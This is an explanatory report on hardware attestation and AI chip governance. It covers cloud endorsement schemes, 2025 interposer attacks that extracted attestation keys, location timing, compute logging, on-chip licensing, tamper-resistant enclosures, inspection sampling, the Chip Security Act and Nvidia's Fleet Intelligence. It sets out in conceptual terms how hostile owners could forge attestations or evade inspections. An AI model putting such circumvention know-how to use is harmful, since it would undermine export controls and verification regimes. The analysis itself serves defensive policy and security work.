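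| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ID list | Whoever keeps the list | Any TEE with a Chip ID | Keeping the list current |
| VLEK | A cloud provider, through AMD | SEV-SNP | Registration with AMD |
| POE | The owner, or someone acting for it | SGX and TDX | Keeping an inventory and renewing endorsements |
| DCEA | A cloud provider, through a TPM | TDX so far | 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM statement, and TPM access |
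| Proof of Cloud registry | Members of the alliance | Machines that members have verified | Visits and votes |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and, in emulation, Arm | About 5 milliseconds per check, plus an inventory |

### What providers had adopted in 2026

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed the main providers. Microsoft already uses a virtual TPM to sign evidence that a CVM is running in Azure. But the processor's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and customers can't confirm that this layer matches the source code Microsoft has published. Amazon's Nitro system puts the software measurement and Amazon's signature in a single document, which is easy to check. Nitro does not encrypt memory, however, so it would not stop an Amazon insider with physical access.

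Google did not sign a statement of custody for its TDX or SEV-SNP machines. It publishes the firmware for its CVMs, but anyone with suitable hardware could run the same firmware elsewhere. Google was reportedly working on a way to link quotes to its machines, which might be ready by the end of June. It signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, and Phala now uses Google's virtual TPM together with TDX attestation when dstack runs on Google Cloud.

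Smaller companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out whole servers with TDX but offered no endorsement of their own. POE would let them vouch for their machines as the largest providers do. According to the post, providers will probably wait until Intel includes POEs in the quote itself, since they might otherwise have to rebuild their systems later.

The post described the POE tools as unreleased, but Benny_Intel has since announced a first version in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's forum. That version extracts the identifiers from Intel's certificates and attestation quotes. By July, Bronk and colleagues had listed open-source tools that also sign and check POEs. TEE Anchor's code is public too, but Sakurai leaves operational deployment to future work.

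### Custodians who cheat, obey orders or lose track of machines

An approved organisation can attach an interposer to its own server, and the customer's checks will still pass, as they did when processor A was on the list. Sakurai excludes this attacker and makes each organisation responsible for its physical security and its suppliers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack. This argument is plausible for a large provider with many customers, but much weaker for a small operator with one very valuable secret on its machines.

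Governments can also put pressure on an honest organisation, and its endorsement wouldn't reveal that it was acting under a secret order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Because these letters demand records, not the installation of an interposer, the figure doesn't show how often a government could force a physical attack.

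The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She argues that a provider would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. The post's author accepts this for a particular company under a particular legal system, but doubts that it applies to servers elsewhere.

An endorsed server can also be moved. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data-centre operator who takes one out of the building. Its PIID stays the same, so it continues to pass until the POE expires or the provider updates its inventory. With Intel's default lifetime, this could take almost five years. A server sold without being reset or having its certificate revoked causes the same problem, even if everyone is honest.

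For the same reason, most of these schemes provide only indirect evidence of where a machine is. VLEK, POE and TEE Anchor identify an organisation, and the customer assumes that the server is in one of its buildings. A company with data centres in ten countries could use the same kind of endorsement in all of them. The Proof of Cloud registry does record a location, but the witnesses confirmed it only on the day they visited. (Timing how quickly a chip answers signals is a different approach, which proposals for chip governance have taken up.)

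### What open networks give up

If a blockchain network that used to admit anyone with a valid attestation also starts to require an endorsement, newcomers need approval from a cloud company, a hosting provider or a group of witnesses. A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether this amounts to conceding that TEEs don't work and that everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

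The author replied that the attacks require physical access, which large data centres control, and that POE and Proof of Cloud could let networks rely on other organisations too. This is a fair answer for a network that wants a wider choice of hosts, but it does not restore the original arrangement, in which a stranger could run a server at home without anyone vouching for them. Each network still has to decide which endorsers to accept. If it accepts any company that signs its own POE, an attacker can set up a company and endorse their own home server.

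## What chip governance needs from attestation when the owner is the adversary

A cloud customer who distrusts one hosting company can rent from another, or accept only machines that a reputable provider vouches for. A government that wants to know whether an exported AI chip is still in Malaysia has no such choice, because the buyer it suspects holds the chip. A country that wants to check whether a rival's data centre complies with a treaty is in the same position, and an endorsement signed by the rival would be no more trustworthy than the rival's own claim to comply.

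Proposals for chip governance nevertheless rely on evidence from such machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would confirm their location, report what they computed, or refuse to run without a licence. It presents AI chips as a promising place to apply rules because hardware, unlike software, can't be copied, and only a few companies make it. Reliable checks might also let governments permit exports they would otherwise ban.

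### An owner who gains from a false report

A large cloud provider that attacks its customers risks losing all of them, while a smuggler makes money only if the deception works. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The $1,000 of equipment used in TEE.fail is trivial by comparison.

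A cloud customer has something the operator wants, and can withhold the decryption key if attestation fails. But by then a regulator has usually already let the chip leave the country. A failed report gives the regulator grounds for suspicion, but the chip keeps working and someone still has to find it.

Under a treaty, a country may distrust the chip's vendor as well as its owner. China would have little reason to accept attestations from an American data centre if the US government could make Intel help forge them with its root keys. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They aim for verification that works even against states determined to hide violations.

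Some chip owners are less dangerous than this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A company that trains models in its own country risks fines if it cheats, and its staff may report it, so a check that only makes cheating harder could be enough. A state can order its engineers to cheat and punish anyone who reports it.

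### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks are the simplest of the three uses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip's owner could use them to show that the chip has not gone to a restricted buyer. The chip could just state its location, but an owner might be able to alter the statement. A timed reply is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
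2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled both ways, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which puts the signing key within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner might have a faster connection, such as a radio link, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit is then 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the key cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese coast, on the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

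Delays can only make the key look farther away than it is. But replies from honest owners' chips are also delayed, because networks take indirect routes and their equipment needs time to forward each message. Each extra millisecond that the regulator allows adds 150 kilometres to the cautious limit on the key's distance. This matters near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive replies in less than a millisecond to rule out China as the key's location.

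The timing of the reply shows where the signing key is. That is also where the chip and its workload are, provided the key cannot leave the chip. If someone has copied the key, the timing shows only where the copy is, and the chip could be anywhere.

The identity key inside an Nvidia GPU would suit a location check better than Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which an owner can extract with an interposer.

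A relayed attestation does less harm here than in the cloud. Forwarding the random number to a distant chip takes time, so a relay cannot make that chip look closer. Another chip near the server could reply quickly, but its signature would not match the distant chip's public key on record. The regulator therefore needs a complete list of exported chips and their public keys, and has to request an attestation from each chip individually.

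A smuggled chip may also never reply. Broken and disconnected chips don't reply either, so the regulator has to decide how long to wait before treating silence as a violation.

Even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need evidence about a chip's users and their work as well as its location.

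### Reporting what a chip computed

Some AI rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

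Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. An inspector could then learn whether the owner followed a rule without seeing the owner's model or data. The proposal relies on secure boot and confidential computing. The hardware would have to keep the owner's secrets from the inspector and stop the owner from altering the evidence.

On current Nvidia systems, evidence of the work a GPU has done would depend heavily on the server's processor. The GPU's signed report covers its firmware and settings, but not its work. A log of that work would have to come from software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM). On an Intel server, an owner who had extracted the processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) could forge an attestation that approved logging software was running, so the inspector would have no reason to believe the log.

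Adding a GPU report would not fix this, because the report could come from a GPU in another machine, as in the dstack demonstration. A list of registered GPUs would expose a substitute, but even a report from the right GPU would not confirm that the log is accurate. On AMD servers, if the logging software signs its entries with a key in the CVM's memory, the owner might also recover that key with an interposer.

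A GPU that measured its own work would not have to rely on the server's processor. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. The GPU could in principle sign these counts with its own key, so secrets stolen from the server's processor would not affect them. However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile owner.

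Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG, which gives each AI chip a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, and count operations without double-counting. A protective enclosure would hold both the processor and any key it used to sign its reports. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

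Better attestation would help with declared chips, but it cannot reveal chips that the inspector does not know about. Suppose a treaty limits a training run to 1,000 units of computation, and a developer uses 20 chips that each perform 60 units, for a total of 1,200. If the developer declares only 16 of the chips, their reports will all be correct but will add up to only 960. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing, including hidden data centres, as a separate task.

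### Licences that the chip checks itself

Location checks and workload reports only produce evidence, while a licensing system would make the chip enforce the rule. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a high-performance chip works only if it has a valid licence. They present it as an option when the risks are high or the chip's owner is less trusted.

Petrie has proposed a design for this, which Ansari summarises. The chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. In simplified form, a block would work like this:

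1. The block generates a random number.
2. The licensor, such as a government agency, signs a licence for that number with its private key. The licence grants a certain amount of computation.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The block subtracts each authorised computation from the allowance, and stops its piece of logic when the allowance runs out.

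Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

In this design, the licensor keeps the most important secret, the private key. The chip holds only the public key, so an owner who read everything in the chip still could not sign a licence. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys from software that was producing signatures, whereas these blocks only check them.

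The chip must still protect the integrity of the licensing circuits. An owner who could replace the public key, control the random number or reset the allowance would not need the licensor. Petrie's design stores the public key in memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory. The design's many blocks provide redundancy, but Ansari points out that they are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. The allowance also needs freshness. If it were kept in the server's main memory under current encryption, an owner might be able to restore an earlier, larger value.

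The licensor's private key would be an extremely valuable target, because anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts licenses signed with it. But the licensor can keep the key in a secure building and, unlike a chip owner who wants to break the rules, has good reason to guard it.

Licensing can also inherit the weaknesses of the other two checks if the licensor renews a licence only after receiving evidence that the chip is in an approved country or has done only permitted work. If a stolen processor key or a relayed report makes false evidence look valid, the licensor will issue a genuine licence to an owner who should not receive one, and the chip will enforce that licence correctly.

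A government that can withhold licences can also use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification systems that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but it could also let one party block action against its own violations.

### Which schemes the 2025 attacks affect

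Nobody appears to have published an attack on a working chip-governance system of this kind, largely because most of the proposed systems have not been built yet. The table separates what the researchers demonstrated in 2025 from what their results imply for chip governance.

| Scheme | What it relies on | Demonstrated | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply using an Intel quote | The PCK | Researchers extracted a PCK | The reply may come from a copy of the key |
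| Location reply signed by the GPU | A key inside the GPU | No extraction through the memory bus | Not yet shown to fail |
| Workload log from a CVM | The processor's attestation and secrets in the CVM | Forged Intel quotes; signing keys taken from an AMD CVM | An owner could invent the log |
| Operation counts signed by the GPU | A key inside the GPU, and its firmware | No extraction through the memory bus | Not yet shown to fail, but the counters were not designed for this |
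| Licence check inside the chip | The licensor's key and the chip's integrity | No direct test | Exposed if the licensor accepts false evidence |

Schemes that rely on a TEE in the server's processor are the most vulnerable. The owner has the same physical access that the researchers had, so the attacks should work with little change. A regulator using such a scheme would have to assume that a determined owner could forge the evidence.

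There is less evidence about keys inside GPUs. Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's attestation without a GPU key, so their attack is little evidence of how hard it would be to extract one. People with physical access have extracted keys from other chips, including AMD's Secure Processor. Using a GPU key to catch ordinary smugglers would be reasonable, but basing a treaty between rivals on one would be reckless until independent teams have tried hard to extract it.

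Scale helps the regulator somewhat. O'Gara and colleagues write that developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers. If the regulator knows every processor's Chip ID, an owner needs a key from each processor to forge evidence for them all. At 15 minutes per server, the longer of the two times reported for TEE.fail, one set of equipment would need about four months of continuous work, not counting the time to open the servers. That might deter a smuggler, but a government could shorten the work by buying more equipment.

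Baker and colleagues expect that owners could probably get around both on-chip checks and separate monitoring devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They therefore combine these checks with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which don't depend on a key in the owner's hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a U.S. bill, would require exporters of advanced chips to use some means of detecting diversion. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It had not become law as of early December 2026.

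Supporters are trying to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their own versions of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were circulating revised text from the Act and several other chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

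Accounts of the bill differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable reports that the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification, while ZDNet Korea says the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote shutdown feature. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which helps explain the difference. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic audits at the customer's site. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but it need not be part of the chip.

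Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options under the bill, each of which depends on a different kind of honesty:

- Inspections work if the inspectors see the real chips and the owner cannot prepare for the visit.
- Company attestations, which here are statements by businesses rather than signed reports from hardware, work if the company is truthful and knows where its chips are.
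- Location signals from the chip work if the signing key stays inside the chip.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is right about the quoted wording, but the Commerce Department could still choose to inspect without notice.

The department would have one year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Because of this wording, the first rules are unlikely to demand new tamper-resistant hardware. They would probably use the attestation features of existing chips, ordinary inspections or both. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill also requires the department to study further safeguards, which could lead to stricter requirements later. ZDNet Korea reports that the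 Commerce Secretary could waive some rules that threatened US competitiveness.

Other measures avoid the tampering problem because they don't rely on evidence from the chip. Under the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, China could no longer buy top-end chips or use them remotely, and this ban would have no end date. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. An employee who sees chips leave a warehouse can report it whatever the chips' attestations show, but the programme would work only where employees are willing to come forward.

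### Nvidia's position and its location software

Nvidia has opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025 it said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, because anyone who obtained the controlling key could disable other people's chips, but a weaker one to location checks, which could use the signing key that Nvidia's GPUs already have for attestation.

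The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, relaying an MIT Technology Review report, the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. Even if Foster is right, building a location check is much easier than protecting it from a hostile owner.

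On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain and said the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer".

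Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company said it aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health and power use of GPUs. It now covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A developer might use about that many to train one frontier model.

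Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a program that the customer installs on each server to collect data about the GPUs and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid reports that the software works with Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips such as the H100, Nvidia therefore depends on data from a server that the customer controls.

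Attestation provides better evidence of a GPU's identity and firmware, but it does not include the GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location from server data and communication delays. If Nvidia times the agent's replies, it locates the server running the agent. To locate the GPU, it would have to time a reply signed by the GPU. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

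This arrangement suits customers who want to prove they are following the rules, and it may expose careless resellers. It offers much less assurance about an owner willing to tamper with the server. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites, but TechRadar reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

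## Hardening attestation against a chip's owner

Several proposed designs would stop the 2025 attacks on attestation keys by keeping the keys out of the memory modules, where an interposer can read them. But the most ambitious designs existed only on paper in April 2026, and a state could probably defeat any of them on a small number of chips. Much of the debate is therefore about whether imperfect hardware is useful if inspectors can check it afterwards.

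### Keeping keys and checks inside the chip

A server could sign attestations in a small separate processor with its own on-chip memory, like the AMD Secure Processor, instead of in main memory, as two Intel enclaves do. WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM could not then have extracted an attestation key from the memory bus. The dstack demonstration would also have failed, because its borrowed GPU report was convincing only alongside a forged Intel quote.

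The chip would also have to store its measurements on the chip itself. BadRAM and Battering RAM got genuine AMD processors to sign false reports by restoring an old measurement in ordinary off-chip memory. A measurement is only a few dozen bytes long, so storing it on the chip should take little space.

A customer's virtual machine would not fit on the chip, so an interposer could still recover its keys, as TEE.fail did on AMD, unless vendors also fixed the memory encryption. But a licence check or an operation counter is small enough to run entirely on the chip, so this defence suits a regulator better than a cloud customer with a large model.

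Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), estimates that a licensing system could run on existing AI chips within a year. The chips would need to verify their firmware, reject older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 meets these conditions.

The owner could still attack the check itself. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the most common physical method is to disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. Buhren and colleagues did this to AMD's Secure Processor. The 2024 paper argues that attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. There is some reason to doubt the claim about expensive equipment, since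 operators once said the same about interposers.

### Taking the host processor out of the chain

Software in a TEE on the server's processor can keep a signed record of how a developer trained a model. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne judged at the time that this approach would be quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access, and TEE.fail confirmed the security weakness six months later.

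If the GPU signed the record, an attacker could not fake it with a stolen Provisioning Certification Key, and checking a list of registered GPUs would expose a borrowed report. The attacker would then have to target the key inside the GPU. Trusted device connections such as TDISP would not help, because they still rely on the processor's attestation.

In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would do this job. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions pass through that processor before reaching the AI chip, so the regulator does not have to trust the AI chip's own attestation.

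A guarantee processor would be hardest for an attacker to reach if it were on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, but only the chip's manufacturer could put it there. Other companies could build one into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. This version is the easiest to add to existing machines, but the card has to read the GPU's memory through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings. It therefore depends on wires outside the chip, the weakness that the 2025 attacks exploited.

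### Sealing the machine

The full design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI chip, all its memory and the guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure before attaching anything to the wires inside.

If the enclosure surrounds only the GPU, the server's memory modules stay outside it, and WireTap and TEE.fail would still work on the host processor. Sealing the whole server would protect both the GPU and the host processor. Someone could still fit an altered memory module, as in BadRAM, before the server is sealed, so the regulator would also have to watch the assembly.

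O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-proof hardware defeats every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware only makes the attack too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

An enclosure can detect a break-in through a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which sensors inside can measure. The mesh can also protect a device that has no power, through what engineers call a physically unclonable function:

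1. The device measures small random variations in its own mesh, derives a key from them, and uses this key to encrypt its secrets.
2. Each time it starts, it measures the mesh again, gets the same key and decrypts the secrets.
3. If someone has drilled through the mesh in the meantime, the measurements differ and the device derives the wrong key. The secrets stay encrypted.

The measurement can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add faster sensors for attacks on a running machine.

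AI chips are hard to seal because they run hot and break often. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs holes in the enclosure, which an attacker could use for probes. A metal foam could let air through without leaving a straight path. Repairs may be a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. Each repair inside a sealed unit gives the owner a legitimate reason to open it. To avoid this, manufacturers could include spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place, at extra cost.

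Strong enclosures exist for small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect that states can defeat the best current enclosures, and say the effort needed per device is hard to estimate. That effort matters because a state that needs a month to open each enclosure is much less worrying than one that can open a thousand in a month.

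### Destroying keys, or the chip itself

An enclosure's response to a detected attack should depend on what the regulator wants from the chip. If the regulator only needs signed reports, deleting the signing key is enough, because the chip can no longer produce a valid report and the regulator will notice at the next request.

Deleting the key does not enforce a licence, because an owner who wants to run forbidden computations has no use for signed reports. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before the owner could reach the circuits that enforce the licence. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do so. Manufacturers could add a charged capacitor to existing designs to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, could scramble the chip's circuits, but chip designers would have to build them in from the start. A more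 experimental option is a reactive coating that burns the chip's surface.

Tamper sensors could trigger erasure of the keys when someone opens the enclosure, before they attach an interposer. This would not stop attacks that leave the enclosure closed, such as those that exploit a firmware flaw or recover a secret leaked through the power supply. The sensors also need their own power, including while the chip is in transit, or an attacker can wait until the device is off.

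False alarms would be expensive. If one chip in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose ten good ones a year. Someone could also trigger the mechanism on purpose. Petrie and colleagues would keep it entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely. This partly answers Nvidia's objection to kill switches, although a guarantee processor that enforces licences could still refuse to let a chip run.

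### Thousands of small checks

In Petrie's design (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025), each of a chip's thousands of licence-checking blocks has its own usage allowance, which resets to zero when the chip loses power. An attacker therefore can't restore an old allowance by replaying memory, the technique that BadRAM and Battering RAM used on other data.

Petrie's design requires an attacker to succeed many times, when one success is normally enough. The attacker has to disable a great many blocks without damaging the logic beside them. For example, if there are 10,000 blocks and each can be disabled safely 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

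That figure no longer holds if one attack works on every block at once. A flaw in the shared design or theft of the licensor's private key would allow this. A sudden change in voltage might also affect many blocks together, so Petrie suggests randomising the time of each check and adding circuits that detect the disturbance. An attacker could edit circuits directly with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a chip, but Petrie argues that the smallest features on modern AI chips are too fine for most such tools.

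He also proposes mixing in blocks of other kinds. One kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the licensor and uses no cryptography. Each licence has to reveal 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences the owner has seen at most half of the secret, and would need about 2^25 guesses to fake the next licence, which takes about a year at one guess per second. Such blocks would still work after a breakthrough in code-breaking, but they store a secret on the chip that an owner could try to extract.

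Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against leaks and voltage attacks. The doubt about leaks applies less to the main design, which holds no secret. Even if the other protections made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5% of the transistors on an H100. The lack of any chip to test is probably a bigger obstacle than space.

The blocks would still accept a genuine licence that an owner had obtained with false evidence. Petrie also suggests that the blocks could one day sign a record of the computations they had allowed. They would then need private keys, which an owner would again have a reason to steal.

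### Companies, groups and states

Ansari argues that calling a chip "tamper-proof" means little without specifying the attacker, because his three tiers of attacker differ in what they could do to it.

Companies that want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting requirement would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and rules, or disguise one kind of computation as another. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can, in principle, deal with such companies.

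Well-funded groups outside government could also measure the power use or electromagnetic signals of selected chips, or disturb their voltage. Petrie designed his blocks mainly against such an opponent, a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a state plants a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

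The 2025 attacks fit this scheme badly. They require physical access to the hardware, but any company can afford $1,000 of equipment and already has its own servers. So physical attacks on server memory, at least, belong in the lowest tier as well.

Ansari concludes that hardware does not have to withstand every attacker, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and groups, and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a state cheats. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but try to detect it.

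This standard is much easier to meet than tamper-proofing, but it assumes that attacks leave traces. On today's servers, an owner can use an interposer to steal a key, then remove the interposer and leave nothing for an inspector to find. Seals would therefore have to cover the memory slots of any processor whose attestation matters.

Tamper evidence also deters only an owner who wants to hide the tampering. Petrie and Aarne accept it for checking past behaviour, but they would require a destructive response to tampering to guarantee future behaviour, because a country that openly abandons a treaty will not care about broken seals.

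### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to open every enclosure. Suppose an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet, and inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random. Each chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

provided that inspection reveals tampering every time. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the owner had altered 10% of the fleet, 30 chips would give about the same chance. If the owner had altered only 0.1%, 300 chips would give just 26%.

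If inspection reveals tampering only half the time, each chip has a 0.5% chance of exposing the owner:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

Inspectors could restore the 95% chance of detection by examining about 600 chips, but only if each inspection has an independent chance of detecting tampering. The owner may have found a way to open the enclosure that inspectors never notice. If there is a 50% chance that such a method exists and the owner is using it, the overall chance of detection is half of 95%, or about 48%, and no number of further inspections can raise it above 50%. This possibility is realistic, since Petrie and Aarne point out that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. Inspectors could reduce the risk by using several kinds of seal and having independent teams try to defeat them beforehand.

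The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot influence the sample. An owner with 1,000 altered chips among 100,000 could report those 1,000 as lost or scrapped, leaving the inspectors to choose from 99,000 unaltered ones. The inspectors would have to demand to see scrapped chips too, and treat missing ones as suspicious.

### The unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues list the research problems that would need solving before states could rely on hardware checks. Several directly affect the defences above.

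Inspectors need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They can scan the layout of a sample chip, but there is no settled method for comparing a scan with the design files at this scale. Without one, a state could plant a flaw in the chip during manufacturing, and seals and random inspections would never reveal it because nobody would have tampered with the chip afterward.

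The field also lacks enclosures for whole servers and thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing. Chip companies would have to adopt these designs. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEGs with devices that intercept traffic between chips. Even with a perfect recording of that traffic, an inspector would still have to show that the chips did only the work the owner declared. Rival states would also need small computing clusters that both sides trust, where they could analyse the recordings without exposing each other's models.

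### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated a FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it only measures power use. New chips take years to develop, so a finished product by December 2026 would be surprising, though another prototype would not.

In the table, the estimate for firmware licensing comes from the 2024 paper and the others from Petrie and Aarne.

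| Defence | What exists | Attack tests | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | Secure boot on current GPUs | Voltage attacks have beaten similar checks on other chips | Within a year |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Seals, cameras and small sealed key-storage devices | Some older seals have failed; none known for AI chips | 1 to 3 years |
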